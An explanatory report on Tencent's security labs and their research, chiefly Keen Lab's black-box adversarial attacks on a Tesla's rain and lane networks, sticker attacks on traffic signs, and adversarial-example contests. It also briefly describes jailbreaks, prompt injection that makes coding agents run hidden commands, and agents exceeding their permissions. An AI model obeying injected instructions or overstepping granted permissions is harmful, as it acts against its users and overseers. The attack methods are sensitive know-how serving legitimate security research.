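# Tencent's Keen, Xuanwu and Zhuque security labs and their move from adversarial attacks to language-model security

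## Which Tencent security labs work on AI, and how are they related?

Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat, employs several teams of security researchers who look for flaws in software and devices so that the makers can fix them before criminals use them. Four of these teams, Keen Security Lab, Xuanwu Lab, Blade Team and Zhuque Lab, have published work on artificial intelligence. The first three became known for breaking into phones, cars, chargers and databases. Zhuque, the youngest, describes AI security as its main field.

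Tencent also builds its own AI models, which it called Hunyuan until it renamed them Tencent Hy in 2026. The labs and the models belong to the same company, which raises the question of how much the labs' skill at attacking systems has helped make the models safe.

### The four labs

Tencent Keen Security Lab dates its founding to January 2016 and describes itself as a transformation of Keen Team, an outside hacking group that already had a reputation. James Fang, a co-founder of Keen Team, had previously worked at Microsoft, according to his Black Hat speaker biography, *Jiahong (James) Fang*. Neither the lab nor Fang gives the terms of the move, so it is unclear whether Tencent bought a company or hired its people. The team's early fame came from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays hackers for breaking into up-to-date products. In October 2016 it won US$215,000 at the mobile edition in Tokyo for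 hacking a Nexus 6P and an iPhone 6s, as Leng (2016) reported in *Chinese hackers win US$215,000 for cracking Google Nexus, iPhones at global competition*. By the time it made a Tesla misread rain and lane markings, the lab was part of Tencent's Cloud and Smart Industries Group, which sells technology to other businesses.

Much less is on record about how Xuanwu Lab began. A search of the lab's blog and conference biographies in October 2026 found neither a founding date nor a parent department. Until early August 2025 its researchers usually signed as "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab", and Keen also places itself under Tencent Security. Since then they have signed as "Tencent Xuanwu Lab". The earlier byline suggests that the lab may sit near Keen in the company, but bylines are weak evidence of who reports to whom. According to Black Hat's *Yang Yu*, the lab's director is Yang Yu, who once won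 a $100,000 bounty from Microsoft for a way to bypass the protections in its software. Of the lab's work before its language-model research, BadPower is the easiest for outsiders to understand. Tencent Xuanwu Lab described it in July 2020: an attacker who takes over certain fast chargers can make them put out too high a voltage and burn the connected device.

Blade Team belongs to the Security Platform Department, which also looks after Tencent's own defences. The Chinese news site Huanqiu puts the department's name in the team's full title, and in 2021 the team's technical leader, Bo Zhang, also helped to build and run the company's intrusion detection, according to Black Hat's *Bo Zhang*. Sources disagree on who led the team as a whole. In the undated slides *IoT + AI + 安全 =？*, Hu Po calls himself its head and a director in the department. But Dou (2017), in *Tencent Security Squad Finds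 Flaw in Google's AI Platform*, names Yang Yong as Blade's head, while Pandaily's *Tencent Security Team*, on the same events, describes Yang as the head of Tencent's security platform. Most likely, Yang ran the department and Hu ran the team inside it.

The search found no founding date for Blade either. The oldest dated account it found under the team's name is Dou's December 2017 report about a flaw in TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI systems. Yet Hu's slides credit Blade with demonstrations in 2014 and 2015 at GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking contest. Either the team is older than its press coverage, or Hu later applied the name to colleagues' earlier work. Blade's best-known find, in December 2018, was a flaw the team named Magellan. The Hacker News (2018) reported that the flaw was in SQLite, a small database inside billions of installed programs, and could let a remote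 attacker run code on devices that used it.

Of the four labs, only Keen and Zhuque have a founding date on record. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *About Us*, Tencent set up Zhuque in 2019 under its Security Platform Department, which also houses Blade. The lab names no founder. Its head in 2026 is Xing Zheng, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the lab's main tool, AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G). A.I.G is an open-source program that tests AI systems by attacking them. The lab's other well-known product detects AI-generated text and images. In its profile, Zhuque mentions that DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, recommends A.I.G. It does not mention Hunyuan, but the profile is so short that the omission may mean nothing.

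### From flaw to credit

All four teams follow much the same routine, called vulnerability disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should not allow. For example, Xuanwu found a flaw that let someone without an account remotely break into a machine running ComfyUI-Manager, an add-on to a popular tool for building AI workflows. The lab told ComfyUI's makers, and according to its public notice of January 2026, the flaw has been fixed.

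Tencent Keen Security Lab began its research on Mercedes-Benz cars in March 2020, according to the timeline it published. By November, the researchers had proved every flaw, and the chains of attack that combined them, in an experimental set-up. They first wrote to the manufacturer, Daimler, on 21 December and sent the full findings three days later. After a first call on 7 January 2021 to clear up questions, Daimler confirmed all the vulnerabilities on 15 January. Proving the flaws took eight months, far longer than reporting them, but was worthwhile because a manufacturer can dismiss a theoretical weakness but can hardly dismiss a working attack on its own product. Researchers withhold the details until the manufacturer has had a chance to repair the fault, because publishing them earlier would give attackers the method.

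The lab mostly gets credit in return. A confirmed flaw usually receives a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the maker thanks the finder by name. Tencent publishes a table of these credits from 2009 to 2022. The oldest entry, a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player, is credited to lake2, Hu Po's handle. Six TensorFlow entries are dated June 2018, about half a year after Blade's first report reached the press, and four of them are credited to Bo Zhang. The table does not include Tesla, although Keen's car research falls within those years. Keen publishes its results on its own site. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also praised Keen informally in 2019, writing "Solid work by Keen, as usual". The South China Morning Post reported the comment in *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws*, along with the fact that Tencent owned shares in Tesla.

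Tencent's Security Response Center (TSRC), first headed by Hu Po, also takes reports of flaws that outsiders find in Tencent's own products. Its rules for handling and scoring those reports go back to October 2012 and had reached version 3.5 by June 2025 (TSRC, 2025).

### When the target is a model

This routine depends on a fault that somebody can repair, so it suits some attacks on AI poorly. For example, Tesla pointed to security updates for the software flaw that had given Keen's researchers control of the Autopilot computer, but called their trick with the lane markings "not a real-world concern".

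The lane trick is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Hu's slides describe a test on a standard set of traffic-sign photographs. People could still read the altered signs perfectly, but the share that a leading neural network recognised fell from 99% to 50%. Correcting a faulty line of code can't fix such errors, because they come from what the network learned in training, which differs from what people see.

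Language models brought two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse a plain request for instructions on making a weapon but answer the same request when it is encoded. Yang and colleagues use a case like this as their example of failure in the model itself. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, because someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. If a programmer asks an AI assistant for help with some code, for instance, and the assistant opens a file containing a hidden command, it may run that command on the programmer's computer. Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, because the injected instructions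 can make the model take actions as well as change its answer.

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with its owner's consent. Before launching a customer-service agent, for example, a company might ask a team to try to talk it into revealing its confidential instructions. Much of the older research was done without such consent. Keen's Mercedes project ran for nine months before the first email to Daimler, so it was not red teaming by this definition, although it ended responsibly.

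Testing a model also requires different evidence from testing a car. One working break-in is enough to show that a car has a vulnerability, but Yang and colleagues argue that for a model the question becomes a statistical one of how often it misbehaves and under which transformations of the request. A single successful jailbreak or refusal is weak evidence of either.

### What *anquan* covers

English-speaking researchers usually distinguish AI security, which protects an AI system from attackers, from AI safety, which prevents harm that the system itself does or enables. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全).

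Hu uses the word broadly in his slides, which date from 2018 or later. Under the English heading "AI Security" he lists the altered traffic signs, the TensorFlow flaws and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company took down within a day because of its racist remarks. Most English writers would call Tay a safety problem. The same ambiguity appears in official documents. TC260, China's national committee on information-security standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* in 2019. The Chinese title uses only *anquan*, which the English title translates as "Security", but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which hosts the translation, describes the paper as covering both AI security and AI safety standards.

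So when a Chinese company reports work on "AI *anquan*", the phrase alone could refer to a patched server, a chatbot that refuses racist requests, a detector of machine-written essays or a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. These require different experts and evidence, and good results in one are almost no evidence of good results in the others. Translating the word as "safety" can make a company with strong server security look as if it had studied severe harms, while "security" can hide real work on what a model says to its users.

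The A.I.G report's contributor list credits Yang Yong (as Yong Yang) with proposing automated assessment of "loss-of-control risks" in AI agents. It describes the proposal in terms of execution risk, misuse of tools and the limits of an agent's permissions. This is narrower than the usual meaning in the literature on the most capable models, where loss of control means that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. The narrower risks are still worth testing for, and an agent that oversteps its permissions may well be an early form of the larger problem.

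### How much passed from lab to lab

Staff records only partly support the idea that the four labs form a line of descent from Keen to Zhuque. The names make the labs look related, since Xuanwu (the Black Tortoise) and Zhuque (the Vermilion Bird) are two of the four guardian beasts of Chinese astronomy.

The clearest lineage is from Keen Team, a group outside Tencent that became Keen Lab and brought at least one of its founders along. Since then, the documented moves from Keen have been out of Tencent. For example, a Pwn2Own 2016 winner who writes as flankerhqd left to lead security at the shopping company Pinduoduo and now also works on an open-source AI phone. A search of the labs' sites, conference biographies and the A.I.G contributor list in October 2026 found no one who had moved from Keen or Xuanwu to Zhuque, though some may have done so without leaving a public record.

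Blade and Zhuque are linked through two people, Huiyu Wu and Yang Yong. Wu leads the A.I.G project, and a Hack In The Box conference biography, *HuiYu Wu Security Researcher, Tencent Blade Team*, lists a researcher of the same name at Blade in 2018. They are very probably the same person, since the employer and field also match. Yang spoke for Blade about TensorFlow in 2017, and nine years later the A.I.G report lists him as head of the Security Platform Department and the person who initiated the tool.

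However, Zhuque is better described as Blade's sibling than its successor, because the two teams existed side by side for more than a year. InfoconDB's *Wu HuiYu* lists a GeekPwn 2020 win beside his post at Blade, which shows that Wu was still there after the contest, and Bo Zhang was Blade's technical leader in May 2021.

It is harder to establish whether the labs passed on their methods. Hu's slides divide the problems of AI *anquan* into deceived algorithms, flaws in the software that AI depends on, and criminal misuse of the technology. A.I.G sorts its targets into infrastructure, tools and the protocols that connect them, the behaviour of agents, and the model itself. Hu's second group corresponds closely to A.I.G's infrastructure layer, and the first is loosely related to its model layer. Zhuque also still does the older kind of security work. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Vghost* concerns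 a flaw in Linux that lets a user with limited rights gain greater ones. All of this would fit equally well with methods handed down within one department or with two competent teams studying the same field some years apart.

Part of Zhuque's method came from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues credit Nuclei, an outside network scanner, with popularising the kind of rule-writing used in their infrastructure scans. Their jailbreak tests, the part of A.I.G most relevant to a language model such as Hunyuan, build on DeepTeam, an open-source framework from Confident AI, and on attacks other researchers had already published.

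## How did Keen Lab make a Tesla see rain and a lane that were not there?

Keen's work on Tesla's cameras grew out of ordinary car hacking. In a 2018 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs*, Tencent Keen Security Lab described a chain of flaws that led from a Tesla's mobile or Wi-Fi connection to the computer that runs Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Tesla fixed the flaws soon after the lab reported them, two of them within days. The researchers then looked for attacks that change only what is in front of the car's cameras and leave its software alone.

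Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, published in March 2019, covers one car, a Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. To develop the attacks, the researchers took full control of their own car's Autopilot computer so that they could feed images to its neural networks (programs that learn from examples to turn a picture into a judgement) and read the output. An attacker would not need that control over a victim's car, because the finished tricks work from outside, but would need a car of the same model to practise on.

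### A score for rain

Many cars with automatic wipers use an optical sensor, which starts the wipers when raindrops on the windscreen reduce the light reflected back to it below a certain level. In software update 2017.50.3, Tesla introduced a function that instead uses a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view, filming through the windscreen. A separate neural network turns each picture into a number between 0 and 1, the likelihood of water on the glass. A control program compares that number with a threshold (Keen gives 0.25 as an example), takes the driver's sensitivity setting into account and sets the wiper speed.

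The researchers began with the wipers because they are simpler than steering, which depends on many parts of the software that constantly exchange information. The wipers depend mainly on one score, and anyone who can raise it without water can start them. Just before the camera's picture reached the network, Keen replaced it with one of its own, then read the resulting score.

### Searching at one answer a second

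The white paper illustrates adversarial examples with a 2014 case by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. A network correctly labels a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers add noise too faint for people to notice, the network labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Attackers usually compute such noise from the gradient, a list of how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker who knows the network's internal numbers can calculate the gradient directly and shift every pixel in whichever direction moves the score as intended. Keen could not do this, because Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to a compact form and built some of its layers as private code. The researchers therefore treated the network as a black box, choosing the input pictures and observing only the resulting scores.

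An attacker can estimate a gradient without seeing inside the network by making a pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the scores. The Tesla's raw camera images are 1,280 by 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million pixels in total, so a complete estimate would take about 2.5 million queries. Each query took at least a second because the researchers had to upload the picture to the car and wait for the answer. One complete estimate would therefore take at least four weeks, and an attack needs many of them. Published methods such as Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) use fewer queries by sampling only some of the pixels, but they were still too slow when Keen tried them.

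Keen also considered training a substitute network to imitate the car's, hoping that a picture that misled the copy would also mislead the original, but this too required too many outputs from the car's network. Taking larger steps in the search did not give good enough results either.

Keen succeeded with particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradient. The method starts with many random guesses, called particles, and improves them in rounds. For the wipers, each particle was a whole layer of noise to add to the picture. Keen used a swarm of 50 and kept each pixel's noise value below 1,000 on a 16-bit scale. In every round the car scored all 50 noisy pictures, and each particle then moved towards a combination of its own best position so far and the best position any particle had reached.

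The white paper gives this rule only in words. Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a 2021 follow-up by Keen with two universities, write it as a formula:

v(t+1) = w · v(t) + c₁r₁ · (p − x(t)) + c₂r₂ · (g − x(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)

For the wipers, x(t) is the particle's noise value for one pixel in round t, and v(t) is its velocity, the distance it moves in a round. The particle's own best value for that pixel is p, and the whole swarm's best is g. w, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

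Suppose a pixel's noise value is 100, its particle's best result so far had 300 there, and the best particle in the swarm had 500. Jing and colleagues set w to 0.3 and both c₁ and c₂ to 1. If both random numbers are 0.5 and the particle was at rest, the pixel's value rises by 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 300, from 100 to 400. In the next round, 0.3 × 300 = 90 of that movement carries over, which lets a particle move past a good position and perhaps find a better one beyond it.

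At one second per picture, a round of 50 takes a little under a minute. After several rounds, the rain score of Keen's example picture rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, more than three times the example threshold. The researchers could hardly tell the altered picture from the original. When they fed the altered one to the car with the automatic wipers on, the wipers started working very fast.

This clearly showed that the network could misread a dry windscreen, but it was not yet much of a threat. Keen shows one picture and gives no success rate across many pictures. More importantly, an attacker who can insert pictures into the Autopilot computer already controls it and can do far more harm than turning on the wipers.

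### From pixels to a television

Adversarial noise that works on a computer often fails in the physical world. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) divides the problem into two conversions. Printing or displaying a pattern shifts its colours, because no printer or screen reproduces every colour exactly. When a camera films the pattern, the lens then distorts it. Attackers usually limit the colour shift by favouring colours that print well, and handle the distortion by optimising the pattern over many random sizes and rotations, so that it doesn't depend on one exact view.

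Keen also had to fool a network that uses the whole image, because raindrops can appear anywhere on the windscreen. An attacker can make a network misread a road sign by changing only the sign, but nobody outside the car can alter every pixel of the image. The researchers first confined the noise to a small patch, which lowered the score but kept it above the threshold. They still could not make the patch work in the physical world, because its shape and brightness were too hard to control.

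The researchers then stopped trying to convert a finished digital example into a physical one and put an electronic display in view of the fisheye camera. They optimised the picture on the display using the car's own score. Every candidate passed through the real screen, air and lens before it got a score, so the search accounted for their distortions automatically.

The choice of pattern also mattered. Keen first tried salt-and-pepper noise, or scattered black and white pixels, but the score barely rose in either grey or colour. The researchers suspected that the camera's resolution was too low to capture such fine detail, especially as the fisheye lens shrank the display to a small part of the picture. Worley noise, a computer-generated texture that resembles stone, water or living cells, worked better. Keen reported that playing this image on a television had the same effect as sprinkling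 water on the windscreen. The white paper gives no score or number of trials for the television test, so its reliability is unknown.

Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* reported that Keen had shown images of water to the camera. The pattern was actually generated Worley noise, which can look rather like water. Keen guessed that the network mainly responds to texture. If so, the television test was more like showing the car a crude picture of rain than adding the invisible noise used in the digital version.

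### Hiding a lane and inventing one

Tesla detected lanes with one large network that also handled many other tasks. One of its outputs was a grid of 640 by 416 values that marked where lane lines appeared in the camera's picture. Other software turned the grid into lines, added them to a map of the car's surroundings and used the map to steer.

Keen first tried to make a real lane line disappear. Since most pixels have nothing to do with the lane, the researchers changed only the line and the area around it. Heavy digital noise removed the line from the network's output, but lighter noise left the result almost unchanged. On a real road, patches around the line removed the left lane from the car's display, but Keen thought a driver would probably notice them. The researchers concluded that the lane detector was robust against this attack, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many pictures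 of broken and partly covered lines.

The detector's ability to fill in gaps in a worn line suggested the opposite attack, because it might also accept a few marks as a line where there was none. Keen added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network marked a lane there with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection and drove towards them in Autosteer, the Autopilot mode that keeps a car in its lane. The car followed the stickers as if they continued its own lane and crossed into the oncoming lane.

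Keen used an optimised pattern to raise the rain score, but its white paper describes no optimisation for the false lane, only a good guess about how the detector would behave. The researchers blamed the steering as well as the network. They argued that a car able to recognise an oncoming lane would have ignored a line leading into it, whatever the lane detector reported.

Jing and colleagues later used the swarm search to attack lane detection on the same model of car with the same software. They described each marking by eight numbers, such as its length, width, brightness and angle, and scored it by dividing the visibility of the false lane in the network's output by the visibility of the marking in the camera's picture. The best marking therefore produced a strong false lane while being hard to see. Because most of the numbers were physical measurements, the researchers could copy the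 best marking onto a road, which they could not have done with a pattern of individual pixels.

Of the five search methods they compared, particle swarm optimisation found the best markings. In one comparison, it reached a score of about 450 in 87 runs of the lane detector, while shrinking a large marking step by step reached only about 369 in 1,262 runs. One winning marking was a centimetre wide. On the road, a car in Autosteer at more than 40 km/h moved 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane, with nobody touching the controls. The researchers describe one such drive and do not say how many attempts they made.

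### Tesla's replies

The third result in the white paper was conventional hacking. Keen's researchers broke into the Autopilot computer and then steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw in updates in 2017 and 2018, before Keen reported the research.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies in full on its site. About the wipers, Tesla wrote that the researchers had placed a television directly in front of the windscreen, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It added that the automatic setting was still a test version and that drivers could always choose a wiper speed themselves. Keen had suggested that an attacker could put a display by the roadside or on the back of a taxi, where advertising screens are common in China, but the white paper describes no test of this. Tesla's objection seems right, since the worst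 documented outcome is that the wipers ran when there was no rain.

Tesla dismissed the lane result, saying that drivers can easily override Autopilot with the wheel or the brakes and should always be ready to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla said the report was not eligible for its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, but praised the "time, effort, and skill" behind it. Some outsiders agreed with Tesla, including Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, who told FreightWaves (*Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*) that Keen had not found a bug, though its finding might merit some changes by Tesla.

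The result matters even without an attacker. If three small stickers can pass for a lane, stray paint or the remains of old markings might too, and Tesla's reply did not address this. Few people would put stickers on a road to crash a particular car, and someone that determined could also cover a stop sign, which would endanger drivers in every make of car.

The argument about the driver is harder to judge. Jing and colleagues calculated that their car took 0.918 seconds to move the 5.1 metres, while drivers need between 1.20 and 1.35 seconds to respond to something unexpected. But 0.918 seconds is probably too short. To move 5.1 metres sideways in that time, a car that starts out straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. A car travelling at 40 km/h in a straight line at 30 degrees to its lane would take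 exactly 0.918 seconds, so the researchers may have assumed an instant turn. A real driver probably had longer, although the car would have crossed the centre line well before it had moved the full distance.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested the argument more directly, though only in simulation. They used OpenPilot, free driver-assistance software that people can add to more than 300 car models. They altered the steering curve that OpenPilot's network predicted, by an amount found in earlier research on real patches, rather than placing patches on a simulated road. Without any safeguard, the simulated car left its lane every time. The simulated driver steered back after a lane warning, or when the car came within half a metre of the line.

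With no other help, a simulated driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of these accidents, compared with 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. The rates in between did not fall smoothly, so small differences mean little, and a driver who follows fixed rules is a poor model of a person in an emergency. Still, the results suggest that Tesla's reply was only partly right. An alert driver helps a great deal, but more than a fifth of the accidents happened even with the fastest simulated driver.

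Tesla did not promise to change the lane detector in either of its replies. Jing and colleagues also reported their attack to the company, which confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer and repeated that drivers must pay full attention. Both experiments used software from early 2018, so they are weak evidence about what the same stickers would do to a newer Tesla.

### Later tests of driving systems

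*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, published by other researchers in July 2019, presented altered speed-limit signs that a commercial car consistently misread in real driving. The researchers called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, although Keen had published its attack on Tesla's rain network that March.

A larger test gave a less alarming result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They presented the work at a security conference in February 2025. The four models came from a list of five that included the 2023 Tesla Model 3, but the researchers did not reveal which one they left out. All the attacks used stickers meant to keep a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit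 sign.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. The attack never worked in 28 of them. The other two, both attacks on the stop sign with the same car, worked every time, though that car still read the speed-limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attacks were mostly tested on academic models. The cars drove at only 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather, so the test shows little about faster traffic or bad light.

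Part of the explanation is how the cars store what they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it and waited for up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed the spot where it had been. An attacker therefore has to succeed only once to fake a sign, but has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect a real sign to hide it.

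Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 50% probability of succeeding each time, independently of the others. Hiding a sign requires all ten attempts to succeed, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Faking one requires only a single success, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Real attempts aren't independent, because successive pictures look alike, so the true gap is usually smaller. Keen found a similar difference with lanes, where hiding one took conspicuous patches and faking one took three small stickers. Keen attributed this to Tesla's training data, and nobody has shown that this kind of memory played a part.

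The 6.67% success rate also does not apply to every attacker. Wang and colleagues designed their stickers on publicly available networks and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. Keen could test each pattern on the car itself, which is slower but does not rely on the effect carrying over. A manufacturer reassured by the low rate is assuming that attackers will not buy or rent one of its cars.

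*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reviews earlier findings that differ on whether attacks on a car's neural network affect its driving. In one, attacks that made a network miss more than 70% of objects had no effect on the driving once the rest of the system was running. In another, patches on the road made a car leave its lane before a driver could react. The paper argues for tests on real hardware with the whole system running. Keen's drive through the intersection was a small test of that kind, because the researchers watched where the car went as well as the network's output.

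Flashing emergency lights can disrupt object detection without any attacker. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *PaniCar*, after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car with its emergency lights off for 15 seconds, then on for 15. With the lights off, the object-detection networks they tested recognised the car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 40% in three of the four networks, low enough for a system to miss the car. The researchers found the same effect in footage from six other commercial driver-assistance products.

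However, these were openly available networks, because the researchers had no access to Tesla's own. The study therefore shows that the lights can spoil images for common detectors, but not whether they caused the crashes. The US road-safety regulator told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked them and replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty, much as it had told Keen six years earlier.

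## What did Chinese hacking contests test about machine learning?

GeekPwn, a hacking contest with roots in the Keen team, invited outsiders to break many kinds of product, and from 2018 it also had them attack and defend neural networks under fixed rules. Cyware's event listing, *GeekPwn*, dates the first contest to 2014 and counts eight sessions in Beijing, Shanghai, Macau, Hong Kong and Silicon Valley before the 2018 season.

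### Who ran GeekPwn

The Shanghai security research team KEEN organised GeekPwn, and KEEN's chief executive, Wang Qi, founded the contest, according to a GeekPwn press release about the 2016 event in Macau. Another GeekPwn release from 2016 describes KEEN as the first Asian team to win prizes at Pwn2Own, the contest where Keen Team became well known. Tencent's Keen Lab already existed by then, so KEEN kept its name and chief executive after part of the team moved to Tencent.

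It is unclear whether Tencent owned a share of KEEN or helped to pay for the contest. GeekPwn's (2018) announcement of that year's results mentions Tencent only as an organisation whose people competed. A team called Blade received a special mention in the 2018 live AI contest. It was probably Tencent's Blade Team, whose members competed at GeekPwn in other years, although the announcement does not connect the two.

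GeekPwn seems to have continued as GEEKCON, but the evidence is thin. The best evidence is a 2024 Black Hat conference biography, *Qidan He*, which lists He as a committee member and judge of "GeekPwn&GeekCon". He, also known as Edward Flanker, is probably the former Keen researcher who writes as flankerhqd.

### Machine learning as target and as tool

GeekPwn's 2016 rules allowed attacks on chatbots, image recognition and voice recognition, before it had a separate contest for AI products. At that year's event, Ian Goodfellow showed a panda image that a neural network mistakes for a gibbon, according to TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), an article that GeekPwn sponsored.

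In 2017 GeekPwn added an AI security session. Contestants could attack the software framework under an AI system to stop the system working, which is close to what Blade did with TensorFlow. They could also use AI to carry out attacks. The rules suggested imitating someone's voice to get past a voice check, working out a password from a video of the victim's hand movements, or solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

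Those tasks mix two questions. A cloned voice that opens a lock shows that the lock is weak, but it is little evidence of whether the cloning system is secure. The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), which GeekPwn launched in May 2018, was narrower and easier to interpret because every entrant worked on the same image task.

### The rules of CAAD

CAAD closely followed a competition that Google Brain, Google's AI research group, had organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, directed the new contest. The NIPS organisers had required entrants to publish their code, so CAAD's entrants could start from the previous winners' programs (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, *CAAD 2018*, 2018).

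Both competitions had three parts, and teams could enter more than one:

- In the non-targeted attack, a program altered a photograph so that a classifier would give it any wrong label.
- In the targeted attack, the classifier had to give it one particular wrong label, which the organisers chose.
- In the defence, a program had to label the attacked photographs correctly.

The photographs resembled those in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, but the organisers kept the final test pictures secret. Attackers also could not see the defenders' programs. So, like the designers of the traffic-sign stickers, they developed their alterations on other networks and hoped they would also work on the defenders' programs.

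A limit on the change to each pixel kept attackers from simply replacing the photograph. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and i any single brightness value in it, the CAAD rule was:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 32 for every i

Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so with a limit of 32, a value of 100 could end up anywhere between 68 and 132. The 2017 limit had varied between 4 and 16. A change of 32 is an eighth of the full range, which people would probably notice on a plain background such as a clear sky.

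CAAD gave attackers more room but less time per picture. In 2017 a program had 500 seconds for 100 pictures, or five seconds each. In 2018 it had 1,000 seconds for 1,000 pictures, or one second each, though on a faster graphics processor.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, describe how the organisers scored the defences. A picture counted only if the defence labelled it correctly in every version that the 48 competing attack programs had produced:

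score = pictures labelled correctly in all 48 versions ÷ all pictures

This is a severe test. If a defence had a 95% chance of labelling each attacked version correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 48 right, and so its expected score, would be 0.95⁴⁸, or about 8.5%. To score 50%, it would need to be right about 98.6% of the time. Real attacks resemble one another, so their successes overlap and the score falls less than this, but one unusual attack can still sharply lower the score of a defence that resists the other 47.

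Xie and colleagues present this "all-or-nothing" scoring as new in 2018, so Sharma and colleagues' statement that the two competitions differed only in their pixel and computing limits seems incomplete. Neither paper explains how the organisers scored the attacks.

A fixed limit also doesn't show how close a defence came to failing. Under CAAD's rules, a network that fails after a change of 5 gets the same result as one that holds out until 31. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*, a contest from the same year, measured this difference. For each picture, its organisers recorded the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model, and the model's score was the median over all pictures. A model that misread the unaltered picture got zero for it.

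### Winning against the clock

Nearly a hundred teams entered CAAD online, according to GeekPwn. Sharma's team won both attack contests and came third in defence. It almost certainly received $38,000 in total, from two first prizes of $16,000 each and a third prize of $6,000. GeekPwn says the $38,000 was "in addition" to these prizes, but the prizes for all three contests add up to $99,000, which leaves only $1,000 of the advertised $100,000.

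Sharma and colleagues began with the attack that had won in 2017. It repeatedly makes small changes to a picture, each computed to mislead several known networks at once. With one second per picture, there was time for only seven rounds, and the attack placed seventh in CAAD's development stage. The team then switched to a neural network trained in advance to turn any photograph into an adversarial one. Because the slow part, the training, happens before the contest, the time limit hardly matters.

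In the team's own tests on 1,000 pictures, the 2017 attack fooled that year's winning defence on 69.9% of them, and the pre-trained network fooled it on all 1,000.

The altered pictures contained jigsaw-like patterns, and classifiers tended to label them "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the photograph showed. Sharma and colleagues expected their defence to face their own attack, among others, so they told it to give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle". In their tests this raised its accuracy against that attack from 23.8% to 42.0% and made no difference against the 2017 attack. The researchers acknowledge that the gain depended on knowing the attack perfectly. The trick was sensible in a contest but would be nearly worthless elsewhere, because an attacker could change the pattern and the classifier would misread real jigsaw puzzles.

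Targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a chosen label, were much harder. Against the same 2017 defence, the old winning method never succeeded. Sharma and colleagues raised the success rate to 62.0% by slightly blurring the computed changes and randomly resizing the picture in every round. In an earlier test, random resizing alone succeeded 0.05% of the time after ten rounds and 68.9% after a thousand. The contest allowed time for only about ten rounds, so its results show what an attacker can do in a second, while someone preparing to fool one particular camera could spend days.

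### What the best defence cost

Xie and colleagues at Facebook's AI research group and Johns Hopkins University built the winning defence. They used adversarial training, which means attacking the network while it learns and training it on the attacked pictures. They ran 30 rounds of attack before each learning step, so training took about 30 times as much computation as usual. Training one of their basic networks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

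They also added blocks inside the network that average each part of its internal representation with similar parts elsewhere. A small change to the pixels tends to grow as it passes through a network, until false signals are stronger than the real ones. Averaging suppresses some of the false signals.

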